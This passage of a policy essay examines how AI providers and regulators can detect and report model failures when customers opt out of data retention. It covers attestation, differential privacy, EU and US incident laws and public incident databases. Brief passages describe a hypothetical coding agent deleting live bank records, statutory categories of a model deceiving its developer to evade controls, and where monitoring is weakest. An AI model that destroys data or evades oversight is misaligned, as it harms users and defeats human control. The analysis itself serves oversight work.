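However, a program that reads a merger plan and discards it is very different from an employee who reads it and remembers. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the text. But the customer still has to trust a description of the program. Software that looks for hacking could be changed to look for mergers, even if the customer held the encryption keys, as long as the program had permission to use them.

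### Proving which program reads the text

*Confidential computing* addresses part of this worry. The administrator of an ordinary computer can usually read whatever its programs have in memory, even if the files on the disk are encrypted. A processor designed for confidential computing can run a program in a sealed area of memory and encrypt everything there, so the administrator cannot read it.

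The bank also needs to know which program is in there. For this it uses *remote attestation*, which could work as follows:

1. The bank encrypts its conversations and keeps the key on a server of its own.
2. The provider loads the monitoring program into the sealed area. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The bank's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the bank has approved.
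4. If they match, the server sends the decryption key to the sealed area. The program reads the conversations there and sends out an alert if it finds something.

If an engineer at the provider added a line of code that copied the conversations elsewhere, the fingerprint would change and the bank's server would not send the key.

The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. Somebody has to inspect the code first, and a provider may be reluctant to publish its detection rules because attackers would study them. An independent auditor could inspect them privately, but then the bank has to trust the auditor.

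Alerts can also leak information. A program that can write free text in an alert could copy out the whole conversation. If it can choose only from ten categories and four severity levels, there are 40 possible alerts, so each carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, roughly enough for one letter of the alphabet. A malicious program would need hundreds of alerts to leak a paragraph, which the bank would probably notice. OpenAI's decision to limit alerts to category and severity is therefore a real protection, provided the lists are short.

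In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. He lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the difficulties. Every new software version has a new fingerprint, so if the provider wants to respond to an attack within an hour, thousands of customers have to approve the change in that time or let someone else approve it for them. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get data out of supposedly sealed memory.

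OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's EFS announcement both describe protections based on encryption keys and limits on staff access. These protections are valuable but harder for a customer to check than confidential computing, which neither document mentions.

### Clio's summaries

A provider can also study what its customers do without analysts reading conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. Claude reads each conversation and extracts a few features, including a short description of the topic that omits personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title and a summary. The system drops groups that come from too few users or conversations, and a final check removes summaries that could still identify someone. An analyst might see what share of conversations concern tax returns, but not what anyone's return contained.

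Clio could be very useful for finding failures that nobody has defined in advance, which signals with fixed categories miss. For example, if an agent followed folder shortcuts into live files at hundreds of companies, Clio might put descriptions of those sessions in their own group, and an analyst would notice it.

The minimum group size can hide rare failures. If the system dropped every group with fewer than 50 users, a mistake that had affected 40 companies once each would not appear in the results. The minimum protects privacy, because a description of something that happened to one person can easily identify her. Lowering the minimum would reveal rarer failures but put more people at risk of being identified.

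Clio also needs access to the conversations, and Anthropic excluded organizations with zero-retention agreements from it. Running a separate copy at every bank wouldn't solve this, because a problem that occurred once at each bank would form a group of one in each copy, and the software would drop it. The descriptions of conversations would have to leave the banks before the software grouped them. Many banks would refuse even that, since a single sentence could reveal an unannounced merger. They might accept a sealed area of memory that received descriptions from many banks and released only the large groups, but all the banks would have to approve the same program.

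### Counts with noise

A total can also reveal something about a person. Suppose a hospital's running total of failures rises from seven on Monday to eight on Tuesday, and only one doctor used the system in between. Anyone who knows this can tell that the eighth failure was hers.

*Differential privacy* prevents such conclusions by adding random noise to the result. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that calculates the published result. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every possible set of results S,

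P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. Someone who sees the total therefore learns very little about whether that person had a failure.

If the hospital can be trusted with the true count, the noise can be small. When each person can change the count by at most one, the standard method adds a random number from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A true count of 100 would be reported as between 97 and 103 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

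Users who don't want anyone to have their true answer can use *randomized response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys about sensitive subjects. Each user's computer randomizes the answer before sending it. To the question "Did the model cause a failure this month?", it sends the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, it sends the true answer 73.1% of the time, so a "yes" from any one user is only weak evidence of a failure.

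The provider can still estimate the total, because it knows how often the computers lie:

estimated failures = (number of "yes" answers − 0.269 × number of users) / (0.731 − 0.269)

Suppose there are a million users and 100 of them had a failure. If nobody had had one, the lies alone would have produced about 268,941 "yes" answers. The 100 failures raise the expected number by 46, to about 268,988. But chance typically moves the number of "yes" answers by

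√(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) ≈ 443

The formula requires dividing by 0.462, which turns the 46 into 100 failures and the 443 into noise of about 960. The estimate could easily be 1,000 or minus 800, so the 100 real failures in the data can't be distinguished from the noise.

Less privacy gives less noise:

| ε | Chance that a computer lies | Most that a "yes" can raise the odds that the user had a failure | Typical noise with a million users |
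|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.7 times | 960 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 20 times | 235 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 148 times | 83 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2,981 times | 18 |

Even with ε = 5, which is weak protection, the noise is nearly as large as the number of failures.

The method works much better for common problems, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of failures. If 50,000 of the million users had a failure, noise of 960 would be an error of about 2%. Adding users also reduces the relative error, but slowly. For a failure that affects one user in 10,000, the provider would need about 370 million users for the typical noise to be as small as half the number of failures. Few AI products have that many users, and hardly any business products do.

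Companies could get a much more accurate total by counting their own failures first. Suppose the million users work for 1,000 companies, and each company adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to its true count. The noise in the combined total then has a standard deviation of 1.4 × √1,000, or about 45. An estimate of 100 plus or minus 45 is rough, but far better than 100 plus or minus 960. This method protects individual employees and clients, but does little to protect a company's reputation, because a bank with 30 failures would report a number close to 30.

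Companies that want to hide their own counts can add random numbers that cancel out when the counts are summed. Suppose banks A, B and C have three, zero and five failures. Each pair of banks secretly agrees on a random number, which one bank adds to its count and the other subtracts. A and B choose 40, A and C choose 25, and B and C choose 12.

| Bank | True count | Calculation | Number sent to the provider |
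|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 + 40 + 25 | 68 |
| B | 0 | 0 − 40 + 12 | −28 |
| C | 5 | 5 − 25 − 12 | −32 |
| Total | 8 | | 8 |

The provider learns that there were eight failures but not which banks had them. In practice, the banks would draw their random numbers from a very large range, so that a single report revealed nothing. They could also add a little noise to protect individuals. The whole total would need only about as much noise as one bank would otherwise add on its own.

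A provider could therefore get a fairly accurate count of failures across its most private customers without seeing any conversations or any individual customer's count. The customers would have to agree on what counts as a failure and look for failures in the same way. The provider would also have to trust their numbers, because a report from a bank that entered zero without checking would look as random as any other.

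## What regulators and public databases receive

A law can require a company to report the failures it knows about, but a provider that doesn't store conversations will know about fewer failures. Suppose providers A and B each have 100 reportable failures in a year, spread evenly across their customers' conversations. A can review 80% of its conversations and B can review 20%. If both find every failure in the conversations they can review, the regulator gets 80 reports from A and 20 from B. B then looks four times as safe, although both companies obeyed the law.

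### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, or in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty falls on the system's maker, the company that puts it on the market under its own name. (The Act uses the word "provider" for this company, but it may have built the system on somebody else's model.)

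The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the maker to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The maker must report as soon as it finds that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

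The 15 days start when the maker, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident, so a missing transcript doesn't extend the deadline. The maker can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, but it must also investigate, and without a transcript it may never be able to complete the report. Authorities then have seven days to act. They can order measures including product recalls, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The risk of such measures gives a company some reason to hope that an ambiguous case doesn't count as reportable.

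Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to look for problems after the sale by collecting and analyzing performance data. The data can come from deployers, so makers don't have to store conversations themselves. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how to analyze the data. Under Article 26, deployers must tell the maker and the authorities about serious incidents they identify, and must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

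When the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared, Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 gives no new date of its own, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

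Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a commitment to monitor models after release. Ezell and colleagues point out that a draft of the code asked companies to report the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable". Companies may not be able to reconstruct much of that chain under zero data retention (ZDR).

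California's law took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

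- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

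The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests would probably not have met that very high threshold, since nobody has reported an injury or anything close to a billion dollars in damage, and the models weren't trying to deceive Anthropic.

California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify incidents, and it can fine them up to $1 million for not following it. A company that promises to search stored conversations therefore has to do so. But the state doesn't directly require any developer to search for incidents, so a company can instead promise only to check requests as they arrive.

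New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four kinds of incident as California's law. The main difference is the reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. A detailed phone call from a customer could start the 72 hours even if the developer has no transcript.

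When the governor signed the original act, she described an agreement that developers could state the limits of their knowledge in reports about models modified by an outside party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The reporting section that takes effect in January doesn't include this provision, but it doesn't stop developers from explaining what they don't know. Such explanations would also be useful in reports involving ZDR customers, because a regulator could then tell whether a report lacks detail because the developer had little information or because it was careless.

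| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who reads the report | Duty to look for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 72 and 73 | The maker of a high-risk system; deployers under Article 26 | Learning of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authorities, which notify the Commission; in some cases the AI Office | Yes, but the method is open |
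| EU, Article 55 and code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Knowing of a serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, to track incidents; the code adds monitoring |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | Only what a large developer's own framework promises |
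| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Determining, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only what a large developer's own framework promises |

The public sees very little of this. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California will publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Mengesha and colleagues write that EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether some groups of customers are missing from the reports.

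### One failure, four laws

Suppose the bank's coding agent deletes live payment records during a cleanup, this time with no backup that can be restored quickly. Customers can't use their accounts for three days and the bank loses $40 million, but nobody is hurt. The bank has ZDR, so the model's provider has only usage totals and perhaps some classifier scores, none of which flagged the session.

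California's and New York's AI laws don't require anyone to report this, because the loss is far below $1 billion and the bank isn't a frontier developer. Even with a $2 billion loss, an accidental deletion might not count as a catastrophic risk. The model would also need to have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

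If the bank is in the EU, Article 73 doesn't apply, even after 2027, because a general coding agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 55 might apply, since a $40 million loss is arguably serious harm to property. But it requires the model's developer to report, not the deployer, and the developer has no record of the session. The AI Office therefore learns of the failure only if the bank chooses to tell the developer or a journalist finds out.

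The bank does have to report the failure to its banking regulator. US rules require banks to give notice within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted their services, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act imposes a similar duty. These rules cover accidents as well as attacks. But the bank's notice could truthfully state that a maintenance task had deleted payment records, without mentioning that an AI model ran the task. The failure would then have been detected, recorded and reported, but would still be missing from every count of AI incidents.

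New York may be better placed here than other places because the department that will receive AI incident reports also supervises banks and insurers. The department could add a question about AI to the outage forms banks already fill in.

The result changes if the failure involves a high-risk system. Suppose the bank had bought a credit-scoring tool built on the same model, and the tool wrongly rejected thousands of applicants because of their ethnic origin. Once the postponed rules apply, the bank must tell the tool's maker and the authorities after it identifies the problem, and must keep logs that investigators can use. The provider's ZDR agreement would then matter much less, because the bank would have both the records and the legal duty to report.

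### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in links, mostly to news articles. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, and Mengesha and colleagues attribute 4,932 of them to 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they come across, though some also search for them. Human editors then decide whether each submission describes an incident. The database's contents therefore depend partly on what a fairly small group of people happen to read.

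The OECD's monitor is larger and mostly automatic. It takes clusters of articles from a news service and classifies them with language models. By mid-2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It finds much more than volunteers do, but it also includes trend stories and sometimes lists the same event more than once.

*Whose Risks Count?* combined these two collections with a third, called AIAAIC, in September 2026. It discarded OECD reports that didn't describe an actual AI harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor. The total is probably the best available estimate of how many AI incidents have reached the public record in that time.

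News coverage favors certain kinds of failure. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and if it harms an articulate English speaker using a consumer product. It is least likely to if the harm is gradual or spread over many people, if the victims live somewhere remote, or if someone has a reason to keep quiet. For example, a shocking chatbot reply can go viral within hours, but a bank that notices its records have been deleted has several reasons not to tell anyone.

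The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where airlines learn from public records of one another's accidents. But *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) accepts the criticism that the database falls short of this aim because news reports rarely explain what went wrong technically. The database relies on what reporters can find out, without the specialist investigators who examine the wreckage and recordings after an aviation accident.

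To improve this, the database's editors began asking companies in 2023 to respond to incidents. Only 5.8% of new incidents since then have received a response. Richards and colleagues argue that the database is still valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react to AI failures. That seems right, because news articles are well suited to recording those reactions.

### Why news doesn't fill the gap

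Combining a provider's records with news reports can still miss most of the failures that the provider doesn't record. Suppose there are 1,000 failures among consumers and 1,000 at banks with ZDR. The provider's records contain 60% of the consumer failures and none of the bank failures. Journalists report 5% of the consumer failures, whether or not the provider knows about them, and 0.5% of the bank failures. Together, the two sources contain about 620 consumer failures and 5 bank failures.

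| | Consumers | Banks with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In the provider's records | 600 | 0 |
| In the news | 50 | 5 |
| In the news but not the provider's records | 20 | 5 |
| In either source | 620 | 5 |

News reports add 25 cases, 20 of them about consumers, who were already well covered. Banks account for half of all failures but less than 1% of the combined list. As with the posts on X, the two sources match on banks only because confidentiality keeps bank failures out of both.

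The five bank cases still prove that such failures happen, and a journalist's account may give the provider enough detail to reproduce one. But the cases can't show how common the failures are, and they will tend to be the ones that bank customers noticed.

Companies' reports to investors also omit most AI incidents. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a $40 million loss could be too small for a very large bank to mention. *Whose Risks Count?* examined 1,901 AI incidents that involved listed companies and found that the companies reported only 33 in their filings. Companies had already warned investors about the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents in which they supplied the AI system, but in only 24% of those in which they deployed a system without supplying it. Private companies don't make these filings.

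### Reports and logs from customers

In the invented funnel from earlier, 73 of 1,000 failures at customers who had opted out reached a public database. Only 40% of cases passed the recording filter, and only 35% of the rest passed disclosure. Doubling either rate would bring the total to 145, and doubling both would bring it to 290. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add just eight cases. For failures like these, reforms should start with records and reporting. (For plausible errors that users rarely notice, detection matters much more.)

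The most direct way to improve disclosure is to require deployers to report incidents too, as the EU will do for high-risk systems. A bank knows about its own failure regardless of what data the provider stores. The main drawback is the volume of reports. If 10,000 companies each sent 20 reports a year, and an official spent half an hour on each, the work would occupy about 55 people full time. A threshold, such as a minimum loss or number of people affected, would reduce the volume but also exclude the small failures that often reveal a pattern.

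The privacy objection is that a report can expose a client's affairs or become evidence in a lawsuit against the bank. A form with a few coded fields would address much of this objection, because the regulator needs to know the model, the type of task, the agent's permissions and the harm, but seldom whose account it was.

A duty to report is much less useful if the bank has no logs, so the duty would have to come with a minimum requirement to keep them. The complete logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend would include prompts, web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and the state of its tools before and after. They suggest storing logs longer where mistakes could be serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions. A report could then include a redacted log, and investigators could ask for the full one.

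Storing the logs is cheap. If a bank runs a million agent sessions a month and each produces a megabyte of text, six months of logs take up about 6,000 gigabytes. Storing them costs $120 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. Securing the logs and paying people who can search them cost far more.

The privacy objection to log-keeping is serious. A bank that chose ZDR to avoid having any copy would have to make one, which thieves could steal and opponents in a lawsuit could demand. Logs also show managers what each employee asked. Keeping only the commands an agent ran and the files it changed would expose less, but investigators often need the prompt to tell whether the user misused the agent or the agent misbehaved. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the commands for a year and the text for 60 or 90 days. Customers that use customer-held monitoring already have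 a store of this kind.

Even a careful bank may not have a complete record, because a provider may not show customers all of a model's written reasoning. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider wouldn't keep that reasoning either, so both companies could lose the most informative part of the record. To prevent this, the provider could encrypt the reasoning, leave it with the customer, and agree to decrypt it only for an investigation.

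### Near misses

If the bank restores its folder from a backup in ten minutes, none of these laws requires a report, and journalists have nothing to write about. But the next bank might not have a backup. Aviation learns from such events through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Gailmard and colleagues use as a model. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send it confidential reports of mistakes and close calls.

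NASA runs the system and has no power to punish pilots. It removes names and other identifying details before it publishes a report. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their license. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

An AI version would improve disclosure and collect near misses that existing legal definitions exclude. California already has a confidential channel open to the public, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. But anyone who reports an incident through it has to say why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a restored folder never would. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

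Protection for people who report incidents would be harder to design for AI than for aviation. A pilot fears one regulator, which can take away the pilot's license. A programmer at a bank may worry about her manager, and the bank may worry about its regulator, its clients and its AI provider, which could close its account. An agency can promise that regulators won't use a report against the bank, but it can't easily make the same promise for managers, clients or providers.

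This would require a neutral agency with staff who understand both AI models and the industries that use them. Removing the name may not protect privacy when only a few banks run a particular kind of agent, so the agency might have to delay some reports or leave out details. The reports would also be voluntary, so, like spontaneous reports about drugs, they would be good for discovering problems but poor for measuring how common those problems are.

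### Whistleblowers and auditors

Whistleblower protections help when an organization hides a failure it knows about, and California's law includes some. Employees of a frontier developer who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and the company can't punish them for it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

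This does little to expose failures at ZDR customers. The provider's employees can't reveal conversations that the provider never stored, although they could reveal that it had ignored repeated complaints. The bank's employees know about the failures, but these provisions don't cover them. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law, but deleting a folder usually doesn't break the law.

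Extending the protection to deployers' employees would require relatively little of governments. Companies would have to investigate some mistaken or malicious accusations. Employees might also put clients' privacy at risk by taking their conversations as proof, so the law could protect reports to a regulator while still restricting what employees may copy or publish.

Independent audits can recover incidents lost at more stages of the reporting process than whistleblowing can. An auditor who searches a bank's logs may find failures that nobody noticed, or recognize that an AI agent caused damage the bank had blamed on a faulty script. Auditors could also check the failure counts that customers send to a provider. California requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require anyone to audit incident records.

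A good investigation of one event can also be more useful than a long list of headlines. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to the company's culture. It could be this detailed because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings.

Audits are expensive. By the earlier estimate, one person would need most of a year to read 50,000 conversations, and the auditor would need to understand the bank's systems. Audits also let another stranger see confidential text. Banks already let financial auditors see client records under strict rules, but a hospital patient or a law firm's client may feel differently. An auditor could instead run a program where the records are kept and collect only totals, as the FDA does with Sentinel. That exposes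 much less, but the program will miss whatever its developers didn't think of.

### Publishing what a provider can't see

Even with these remedies, a regulator would not know how much data is still missing. A provider could show this by publishing the share of its use that it can monitor. It already has the billing records needed to calculate that share and knows which customers have zero data retention (ZDR).

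A single percentage would hide too much, as this invented example shows.

| Product | Share of all use | Share the provider can review | Reviewable use, as a share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| Business API | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Coding agents | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 75% |

The provider could say that it can review three-quarters of all use, even though it can't review three-quarters of what its coding agents do. A regulator with the full table would know not to draw conclusions from a low number of recorded deletions. It could also calculate bounds like those described earlier and spot a false improvement when the reviewable share falls in the same year as the failure rate.

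Useful figures would count separately the conversations that staff can read, those that only software can read, and those for which the provider has only classifier scores. They would also show how much the provider examines. Otherwise, a company that stores everything for 30 days and never looks at it could report nearly complete coverage.

Publishing the table would not bring more failures to the attention of regulators or public databases, but it would cost little and raise few privacy concerns, since it requires no access to anyone's conversations. If one bank accounted for nearly all the use in a category, the figures could reveal how much it uses AI, so the provider should merge small categories. Providers may object more strongly on commercial grounds, because competitors could see which products sell. Attackers might also learn where monitoring is weakest, although providers' published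 terms already reveal much of that.

Neither California nor New York includes such figures in what a developer must publish about a new model, which covers matters such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department might be able to ask for the figures without a new law.
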